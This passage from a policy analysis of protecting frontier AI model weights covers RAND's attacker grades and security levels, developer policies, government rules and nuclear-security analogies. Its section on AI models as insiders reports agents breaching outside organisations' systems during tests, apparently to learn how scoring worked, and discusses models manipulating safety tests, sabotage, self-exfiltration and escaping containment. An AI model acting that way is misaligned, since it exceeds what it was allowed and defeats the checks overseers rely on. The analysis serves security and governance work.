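The budget for OC5 is a hundred times that for OC4. A company protected only against OC4 couldn't count on stopping a $100 million operation, which falls between the two.

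Insiders fit awkwardly into RAND's scale. RAND put them in the same grade as criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An employee may know little about hacking but already has access that a gang would have to gain. The scale is cumulative, so attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have all the capacities of the lower grades.

### Five levels of protection

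Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably stop the attacker with the same number. RAND listed minimum measures for each level, and each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

A company can reach SL1 mostly by using modern commercial products and setting them up properly. SL2 requires good practice throughout the organisation and requires the weights to be stored only in a limited number of monitored places. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level.

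SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. The company must give fewer people access to the weights, and those who still need the model must use it through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of security in case one fails. At SL4 the company isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

RAND was less confident about the top level, SL5. It defined a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It also said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

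### How much of this is expert judgement?

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to attack, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also included a few that most commenting experts considered new but likely, or that several experts said had happened in secret.

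RAND interviewed 32 experts to estimate who could use each vector. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts. Only two specialized in insider threats, which the experts generally agreed were a significant source of risk.

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score represents roughly how likely it is that one operation using that vector would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person.

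RAND described the final numbers as a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. They are not true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of scores. RAND also ignored opinions that contradicted known cases.

The scores then helped determine the security levels. Suppose a vector scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the five attackers. The measures against it would first appear at SL3, because OC3 is the lowest grade with a score above 1. RAND adjusted each level's list of measures after further consultation, partly because defences interact and a company needs backups in case one fails. The lists therefore reflect what experts expect to work, not the results of mock attacks on systems built to each level.

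Expert judgement is more reliable for some parts of the scale than for others. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker grades of attacker, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, suppliers, espionage and the abilities of states. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so the case for some of the most expensive defences rests on the estimates the experts agreed on least.

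Counting known incidents wouldn't solve this problem, because the best attackers often stay hidden for years. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND thought its estimates might be too low for this reason, and because states reuse their tools. A method that costs millions to develop may cost little to reuse.

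The scores also refer to a single attempt. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent operations will succeed. A developer targeted by several governments and many criminal groups therefore faces more danger than any one score indicates.

Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly. A developer whose own government might use legal or physical power to take them would have a much harder task, and should not take reassurance from reaching SL4 or SL5.

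### Stealing the ideas instead

In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build better models. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen insight might improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has enough computing power and skilled staff to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop in May 2025 and later discussions with 20 experts. They listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, and proposed five more levels of protection against the same five attackers. The experts gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether each attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that the experts disagreed, rather than that they all thought the attack moderately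 feasible.

Important ideas are hard to protect mainly because they may fit into a few sentences. An employee can give one away at a conference or in casual conversation, and limits on how fast data leaves a building would not stop that. The experts worried most about espionage through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some common weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

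The central defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower levels, this means little more than sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, researchers could work on the most sensitive ideas only in approved secure places. Their travel could be restricted, and they might have to live on site. Most experts with a background in intelligence considered the advanced physical measures essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the cost.

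A company can use the framework to look up what it would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular grade of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say explicitly that the framework doesn't determine whether the insight is worth protecting or who is likely to try to steal it. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, but it needs a reason from outside the framework for choosing those attackers.

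### The companies' choices

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first tied the protection of its models to their capabilities in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original approach as "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

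Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors don't, but it promises to delay its own work in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over them.

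Google DeepMind tied capabilities to RAND's levels more directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It too described these as recommendations for the field, and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. The table compares the two. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it already uses, and isn't the same as RAND's SL3.

| Capability of the model | Protection | Attackers to stop | Attackers left out |
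|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Company plan: ASL-3 or better | Individuals and fairly small teams | Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, under ASL-3 |
| **Anthropic:** replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Company plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | Well-funded and well-staffed groups | Anyone bound by credible safety rules for the whole industry |
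| **Anthropic:** has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a catastrophe | Company plan: monitoring and published risk reports. Industry: a strong argument that sabotage won't happen | The AI system itself | None named |
| **Anthropic:** automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Company plan: security research and logs of all critical development work. Industry: roughly SL4 | Groups backed by leading states; insiders up to the chief executive; AI systems | Anyone bound by credible safety rules for the whole industry |
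| **Google DeepMind:** gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks | SL2 | Professional opportunists | Insiders, organised criminals and states, by RAND's definition |
| **Google DeepMind:** substantially speeds up AI research | SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | States, by RAND's definition |
| **Google DeepMind:** fully automates AI research | SL4 | Routine state operations | Top-priority state operations, by RAND's definition |

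OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. It described the kinds of security controls OpenAI would use, such as restricted access and outside audits, instead of choosing one of RAND's attackers to defend against. Such a list is easier to check than a claim that spies would be stopped, but outsiders can't tell from it how capable an attacker the controls should stop.

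### Why Anthropic left out some insiders

Before May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

The company gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It expected the danger from weapons to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought they were more likely to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. It judged that employees added little to this risk, because perhaps only a few could steal the weights. For the automation of AI research, it was mainly concerned about sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

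This argument uses the consequences of a theft to decide which attackers to protect against, which most security policies don't do. But the number of employees able to steal the weights matters less than what one of them could do. A single thief could publish the weights, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument works only if such an employee is very unlikely to steal them, or if the model would add little to what other unguarded models already offer.

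The exclusion also means that ASL-3 could fall short of SL3, because RAND's example of an insider at OC3 is a senior member of the research team, who may well be sophisticated.

The industry recommendations go much further once AI can automate research. Anthropic would then want controls on employees with the highest level of access, including its chief executive.

### Is SL4 enough against a state?

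For automated research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and says this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. Yet SL4 is meant to protect against routine state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

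An earlier proposal drew a similar objection. *The Checklist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about what AI safety will require, called for defences against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, while predicting that the weights would be among the most sought-after resources in the world. A commenter thought SL4 was too low for something so valuable.

Anthropic wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible safety rules, and says that developers under such rules needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. SL4 might be enough if the rules covered every leading state, but that assumes a lot, because a government can sign an agreement and still spy on the other parties. Without that assumption, Anthropic's own test seems to require SL5.

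### What governments require

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to specify which attackers they protect against. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must define a security goal that specifies which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and may soon be able to do.

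The Code doesn't specify the attackers' numbers, budgets or skills, so two developers could both list insiders when one means a careless new employee and the other means a senior engineer whom a foreign government has recruited. Developers also judge for themselves whether to expect an attack by a state. But a signatory can't omit insiders, and a regulator can ask it to explain the limits of its goal.

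American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Developers may leave out details that would endanger security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law specifies a minimum attacker that the protections must withstand, so a developer could comply by frankly describing modest protection.

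The definition of a reportable incident also matters. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. The broader definition makes more sense for theft, since the authorities would want to know about it before anyone used the stolen model to hurt people.

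### Does any developer meet the higher levels?

Most of the public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic says it maintains its ASL-3 protections. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of planned security measures, many of which it said were already in place. The list included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, and using fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic has also assessed its own risks, including its security controls, in the first of the regular reports that its new policy requires.

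Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out the company's goals, omits some details to avoid helping attackers. The policy requires Anthropic to have outside experts review any risk report that covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases. A separate yearly third-party review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its defences would work.

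The clearest outside estimate of developers' security is an informal one from Thiergart. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she thought most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, and others were well behind. Her estimate is now more than a year old and was based on her dealings with the companies, not on an audit. She also mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design, which at least shows that a company with a strong reputation for security can miss an insider.

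No outside body appears to have published an assessment confirming that any developer meets SL4 or SL5. This doesn't prove that none does, since some may be keeping their progress secret. But a company's promise to aim for SL4 isn't evidence that it meets that level.

SL5 may be technically possible for limited uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for running finished models at that level, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and software whose critical parts engineers have checked mathematically. RAND says developers could build these data centers now with proven technology. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would suit national security work better than a popular chatbot. The design covers only running a model, so the company would still have to protect the weights during training.

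Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't close the gap, although companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A developer loses sales if its weights are stolen, but other people bear much of the harm if the thief uses them in an attack. The developer therefore has a reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

### Is the model itself an insider?

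RAND's 2024 grades describe human attackers. By 2026, developers were giving AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) access to internal code, computers and research. An agent with that access can do many of the things that make an employee dangerous.

That July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, so this was not an attempt to steal weights. But it showed that agents working inside a developer's systems could take serious actions that nobody had authorised.

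Anthropic now explicitly counts AI systems among its insiders. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or AI. The measures against insiders in the EU's Code also cover models that might copy themselves out of a developer's systems. Thiergart had called for this in 2025, and warned that AI insiders might behave in ways that companies had no experience with.

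The label is useful because some of the ordinary precautions also apply to AI agents. A company can give an agent only the access it needs for a task, keep it from reading the weights directly and require approval before it does anything sensitive. It should limit the agent's access to information in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might reveal secret research to an employee who has no permission to see it, even if neither is trying to steal anything.

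An employer can check people's histories and rely on the fear of prison to deter them, but with a model it has to rely on tests of behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate those tests. A model may also help to produce the evidence that the company uses to decide whether the model is safe.

Requiring a second approval is less useful when both approvers are copies of the same model. Suppose that any one approver, human or model, wrongly approves a dangerous request one time in a hundred. Two people who make independent mistakes would both approve it one time in ten thousand. Two copies with the same flaw might both approve it nearly one time in a hundred, so the second check would add almost nothing.

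An AI insider also fits poorly into RAND's grades. The insider at OC3 has valuable access but far less skill and money than a criminal gang. An AI agent might combine an employee's access with an expert hacker's abilities, and the company might supply the computing power to run a thousand copies of it. SL3 could then be too low even if no outsider is directing the agent.

The model arguably belongs in its own category. Calling it an insider may encourage security staff to look for human motives such as greed or resentment, when the cause of its behavior could be a badly specified task or an outsider's hidden instructions. It may also make containment seem like an ordinary staffing problem. Thiergart doubts that any system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, and thinks strong containment would only delay its escape.

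For now, it is probably most practical to include AI agents in the insider threat but describe them separately. A developer would need to specify what an agent can access, how skilled it is, how many copies can act together and whether an outsider might be directing it. Without those details, the security team would have to guess which kind of insider it has to stop.

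## Which parts of the nuclear method would work for AI model weights?

Much of the nuclear method would work for AI model weights, because it is mainly a way of making decisions. Officials decide how bad a loss would be and who might cause it, then judge the defence against both. The method's physical assumptions are less useful. A plant can weigh its plutonium to check that none is missing, the police may recover what a thief takes, and attackers who fail are likely to end up dead or in prison. These assumptions don't hold when a thief in another country copies a file.

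### Decide the consequence and the attacker separately

Merging these two decisions can hide assumptions about attackers. The 20% enrichment line in American nuclear rules, for example, seems to rest on an old, unstated assumption about how thieves behave. By contrast, when the Department of Energy and the NRC set different threats for material in the same category, auditors could at least ask why.

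AI companies' policies also combine the decisions. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2, which covers a lone professional hacker, for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's reasoning. The company accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, but thinks the people who would gain most from the model have too few resources to be much of a threat to the weights. This reasoning holds only if those people have to steal the model themselves, and a well-funded gang could steal it and sell it to them. For models that speed up AI research, the company also treats harm to innovation as a reason against stronger security.

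An AI version of the nuclear method would record separate judgements about what someone could do with a stolen model, who might steal it, and how much protection is worth paying for. A critic who thought the danger from gangs had been underestimated could then challenge the judgement about who might steal the model without reopening the argument about its use for weapons.

### Let someone who doesn't pay for the defence set the threat

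Brazilian operators who estimated their own threat could save money by choosing weak attackers. In the United States, the NRC doesn't pay for plants' guards, but its staff still changed their 2003 draft of the design basis threat after the industry objected. So the party that pays for security shouldn't choose the threat, and officials also need to finish the threat assessment before anyone discusses what the defenses would cost.

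AI developers both choose the attackers they defend against and pay for the defence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception, because it fixes the attacker at RAND's top grade. The task force developing the standard includes decision-makers at AI companies and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Companies can't claim SL5 if they plan for a weaker attacker, but they can decide not to adopt the standard.

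An intelligence agency would be better placed to write the assessment. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, notes that national security experts have a great deal of security knowledge, some of it classified, that could help protect AI systems. But a government that wants to buy powerful models quickly has a reason to keep security cheap. Legislators with clearance should therefore see the original assessment as well as the final threat statement.

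### Publish the attributes but protect the details

The public description in the NRC's rules lets citizens argue about the kinds of attacker, but not about how strong they are.

An AI threat statement could reveal more than a nuclear one. RAND has published the team size, budget and time it assumes for its grades of attacker, without giving thieves any obvious help. A thief who learns that a company has prepared for a $1 million operation still doesn't know which weaknesses a larger budget could exploit. The government would need to keep secret any unrepaired software flaws, the methods of particular spy agencies and the intelligence behind the assessment.

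The US government is instead keeping part of the category's definition secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence agency, decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities will be classified.

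The order only invites developers to submit such models for review before release. If the government later used the same label to decide which models need strong protection, secrecy would be a problem. A nuclear operator can look up the threshold for Category I before buying any plutonium. An AI developer needs similar notice, because building a secure data centre takes much longer than improving a model.

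### Name who answers for stronger attackers

American nuclear rules limit which attackers guards must defeat, but give no one else a specific duty to defeat the other attackers. AI policy is developing similarly. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum offered "willing" companies new partnerships to help secure American AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The memorandum also told agencies to work with industry on securing data centres (GovExec, 2026). The NSA has a centre for AI security, but the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's work as serving national security systems and the defence industry.

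These offers may be useful, especially since companies probably can't stop the strongest states alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures needed against such states could require government support and years of preparation. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also argues that companies need government help. But offering help to willing companies doesn't establish which agency has failed if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights.

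An AI threat statement would need to name that agency and its duties. Before a theft, the agency might have to warn developers, help them look for intruders and check the backgrounds of staff in sensitive jobs. After a theft, it would have to tell hospitals, software companies and others what the stolen model could do.

### Test the defence with a live opposing team

Mock attacks on nuclear plants have exposed weaknesses that inspectors missed, but guards know roughly when the attacks will come, and each plant faces only a few.

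An AI developer could avoid both problems. A test team can attack a computer network many times a year without telling the security staff, and try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights. Giving the team enough time is harder. RAND's criminal group can work for several months, so a developer that passes a one-week test hasn't shown that it could stop that group. A test team is also unlikely to know the secret software flaws that a leading state might use. The developer can partly make up for this by giving the team an employee's account or control of one computer at the start.

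Live tests may be even more important for AI than for nuclear plants, because calculations are less reliable. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) warns against copying the layered defences of nuclear safety directly. One of its reasons is that duplicate hardware is less relevant to software. A second pump is a useful backup because two pumps rarely break at the same moment, whereas a second copy of a program has the same flaw as the first. Another of its reasons is that it is harder to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail.

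### Review the threat on set triggers

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after certain events, but the NRC's public description has gone years without a change.

Congress has told the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states, but *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, says only that the agency "may update" the guidance "from time to time". Some proposals are more specific. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, want intelligence officials to track signs of dangerous AI capabilities and agree in advance how to respond to them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting a government agency investigate an incident and then require all relevant developers to improve their security. A Senate bill includes the theft of weights in its definition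 of an incident.

For a threat statement, useful triggers might include:

- a theft, or a serious attempt, at any developer
- a test in which an AI system carries out an attack that used to take a team of experts
- a new model that crosses a capability threshold
- the open release of a model as capable as the protected one, which might justify less protection.

Each trigger would need a deadline, such as 30 days, for officials to confirm the statement or change it.

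### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear material accounting, one of the best protections against a lone insider, has no direct equivalent for model weights. If an employee takes 30 g of plutonium, the plant's stock falls by 30 g, but copying weights leaves the original file unchanged. The closest substitute is a record of who used the weights and how much data left the building, stored where the people it covers can't edit it.

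The authorities also can't recover stolen weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government that deliberately releasing weights is irreversible because anyone can then use them, "no matter how malicious or incautious" (MIRI, 2024). Publishing stolen weights has the same effect, and a thief who keeps them can hide copies in several countries before the police arrive.

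Stealing weights is more like nuclear sabotage than nuclear theft in that the defender has to detect and stop the attack while it is still going on. Guards who catch a plutonium thief at the gate can take the plutonium back, but catching a hacker after a copy of the weights has left does not undo the theft.

### Attackers who can keep trying

A hacker who fails can try again the next day if he works from a country that won't extradite him, whereas a team that storms a nuclear plant and fails is unlikely to get another chance.

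A developer facing 100 independent attempts would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one to keep the chance of any succeeding below 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, because defenders can learn from the failures they notice and attackers from the ones that go unnoticed. A threat statement for AI should still describe a campaign, including how long it lasts and how often the attackers can try, whereas a nuclear one can mostly describe a single attack.

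### Hostile states and stronger tools

American reactor operators don't have to defend against enemies of the United States. A similar exemption for AI developers would leave out the attackers the government worries about most. It would also be hard to apply, since a company under attack often can't tell whether a criminal gang or a government is responsible. The NRC's later interpretation of the exemption is more useful, because it sets the limit of the operator's duty by what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them.

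Some attacks by states wouldn't involve stealing weights. According to GovExec, the White House accused China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Securing the weights would not prevent this. An AI threat statement would need to treat theft and distillation separately, just as nuclear rules separate theft from sabotage.

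AI also makes attackers stronger. Nevo expects AI models to help attackers with few resources, which weakens the link in RAND's grades between an attacker's budget and abilities. One person with a good model might do the work of several experts. Rosen and Covino say the estimated performance of AI models is doubling every four months. At that rate, performance would grow eight- to 23-fold in the 12 to 18 months between nuclear reviews. Attackers' success wouldn't necessarily grow as fast, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Still, a threat statement that covered only people and money would soon be out of date, so it would also need to list the AI tools attackers have and what they can do with them.

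### Weights that lose their value

Stolen weights may lose much of their value within months as openly released models catch up, whereas plutonium stays useful to a bomb-maker for thousands of years. In May 2026, Rosen and Covino estimated that China's AI industry was about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this gap between countries is a reasonable guide to the lag between closed and open models. If the lag stays the same, a thief who takes a year to steal today's best model might get one no better than those available for free by then.

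A faster thief would get months of advantage, though, and could use that time to build the next model. The lag could also be longer for models that companies use internally and never release. And if an open model offers the same dangerous help as the stolen one, the danger remains, even though the theft no longer adds much to it.

Officials could relax the security requirements for an old model once an open-weight model matched its capabilities, but the developer would still need a secure building for the old model's successor.

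### Lessons from other regulated industries

The US government requires private companies in other industries besides nuclear power to protect dangerous or sensitive things. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the security rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

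They concluded that such a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check that companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. Several of their cases show what happens when one of these is weak:

- **Chemical plants:** Officials hadn't reviewed or updated the guidance on computer security for more than a decade, and some plants found that the standards no longer applied to them.
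- **Health records:** The government at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- **Military contractors:** Companies could vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found that some didn't even require a second proof of identity at login.

This is good evidence for independent checks but weaker evidence about how to choose the attackers. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to tell which systems produced the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

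Their most demanding proposal for AI would require a new law. A government institute would sort developers into three tiers by the computing power used to train their models, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Developers in the top tier would have to write security plans and defend against states, and government hackers from the NSA or the federal cybersecurity agency would test some of these developers. The institute could fine developers and halt training until they fixed critical problems.

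This proposal categorizes models by computing power and has most of what a nuclear regulator has, except a precise description of the attacker. Mitch and colleagues' example of a requirement is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from stealing or altering the weights. Yet they say such requirements would generally aim for RAND's levels 3 and 4. Level 3 isn't meant to stop states, and level 4 is meant to stop only their routine operations. A developer and an inspector could therefore both accept the requirement but disagree about which attackers it covered.

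Mitch and colleagues also describe two voluntary alternatives. The government could buy AI only from developers that met its security standards, or an industry body could certify its own members. Both would cost the industry less, but a developer could avoid the standards by not taking part. If the standards were too demanding, the developers with the weakest security might be the first to leave.

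### Proposals for a government-set threat

The closest thing in American law to a government-set threat applies only to companies that develop, store or run AI for the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for them. Protection must be proportional to the national security risk of someone stealing or tampering with the system. The framework must also give priority to highly capable systems that are likely to interest attackers, based on risk assessments and threat reports.

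Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the law "an important first". But the law doesn't specify how capable the attackers are, and it requires the Secretary to weigh better security against slower AI development. It set a June 2026 deadline for a progress report but none for the framework itself.

Other proposals cover more developers but are no more precise. Congress Docket's *H.R. 3919* summarises a bill that would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for AI systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* does name a minimum attacker, RAND's OC4 (the routine operations of a leading state). It proposes that a model a company uses internally should withstand OC4 attacks if it poses more risk than the company's best public model. The US government would help with expertise and money.

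That minimum is a good starting point, but officials would still have to describe the insiders, the physical attacks and the AI tools.

### One developer and three models

Suppose a developer has three models, each with two terabytes of weights, and a government agency has written a short threat statement for each model.

| Model | What a thief could do with it | Attackers the developer must stop | Risk left to the government |
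|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, no better than open models | Compete with the developer | One skilled hacker working for several weeks; a careless employee | Gangs and states, which would gain little |
| Model that finds serious software flaws | Attack hospitals and power companies | Ten experienced criminals with AI tools, working for six months; one engineer who can use the weights; one misdirected AI agent | Any operation by a state's full team |
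| Model that does most AI research by itself | Build more powerful models quickly | A state team of 100 working for a year, with two bribed employees and a compromised supplier; many AI agents acting together | A state's top-priority operation; an armed attack |

The government has little to do for the office assistant. The second model, which finds software flaws, is a harder case because a state might well want it. The agency could have NSA specialists search the developer's network for intruders or accept that a determined state might succeed, and it should record whichever decision it makes.

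For the third model, the government could reduce its own share by requiring the developer to use the kind of data centre RAND has designed to resist the strongest states. But the data centre's restrictions would hinder researchers who change the model every day.

Suppose the attackers targeting the second model are instead the criminals, and they can stay hidden in the network for 30 days. If the developer limits the data leaving the facility to less than about 0.77 megabytes per second, they can't copy all the weights before the developer finds the criminals.

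If the attackers are a state team that can hide for a year, the limit falls to about 0.06 megabytes per second. That is enough for roughly 14 answers of 750 words each second, far too few for a popular chatbot. The developer would have to find intruders sooner, serve fewer customers or accept more risk. Other attackers would change different requirements:

| Change in the attackers | What the developer would have to change |
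|---|---|
| The engineer helps the criminals | Encrypt the disks, search people as they leave and require two people to approve access, because a data limit won't stop someone who carries out a disk |
| The criminals get much better AI tools | Repair software flaws within hours and respond to alarms within minutes |
| A state team tampers with equipment | Inspect hardware and buy critical parts from more than one supplier |
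| An armed gang raids the building | Add guards and barriers, and make the disks unreadable once someone removes them |

In every row, a thief could do the same harm with the model, and the developer needs to know where every copy is and report a theft quickly. A rule based only on the model's capabilities could require this tracking and reporting, but it wouldn't give the developer a basis for choosing between data transfer limits of 0.77 and 0.06 megabytes per second.

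### The case against a fixed threat statement

Specifying a threat in writing can discourage a developer from protecting against anything stronger. Once a developer has shown that it can stop ten criminals, it has little reason to pay for protection against 15. Nuclear plants also have little reason to exceed the requirement, because the NRC's exercises don't simulate a team stronger than the design basis threat.

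Companies can also negotiate a weaker design basis threat. An AI company could argue that having to withstand a stronger attacker would slow the country's progress, and the Pentagon's law requires officials to take that effect seriously. The largest developers would have an advantage in these negotiations, since officials would depend on them for technical advice.

The most serious objection to using this method for AI is that a threat statement quickly goes out of date. If officials take a year to agree on what AI tools attackers have, their description will be wrong by the time they publish it. Developers might then spend money defending against an outdated threat, when a better security team would have responded to the new one.

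Without a threat statement, no one can judge whether a defence is sufficient. If a developer calls its security strong and a critic calls it weak, both may be right, because they may have different attackers in mind. Leaving the threat unwritten also doesn't avoid the problems of writing it down. The developer's budget still limits its defences. Its assumptions about attackers still go out of date, but outsiders can't see how old they are. It can still save money by planning for weak attackers, without having to justify that choice to anyone.

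Officials could reduce these problems by treating the statement as a minimum and recording where the final version is weaker than the original assessment. They could also give the statement an expiry date, but a developer can't redesign a data centre every six months, so it may be better to split the statement in two. One part would last several years and cover threats that change slowly, such as armed attacks, bribery and tampering with equipment. The other would cover attackers' software skills and AI tools, and would expire after a few months unless officials renewed it.
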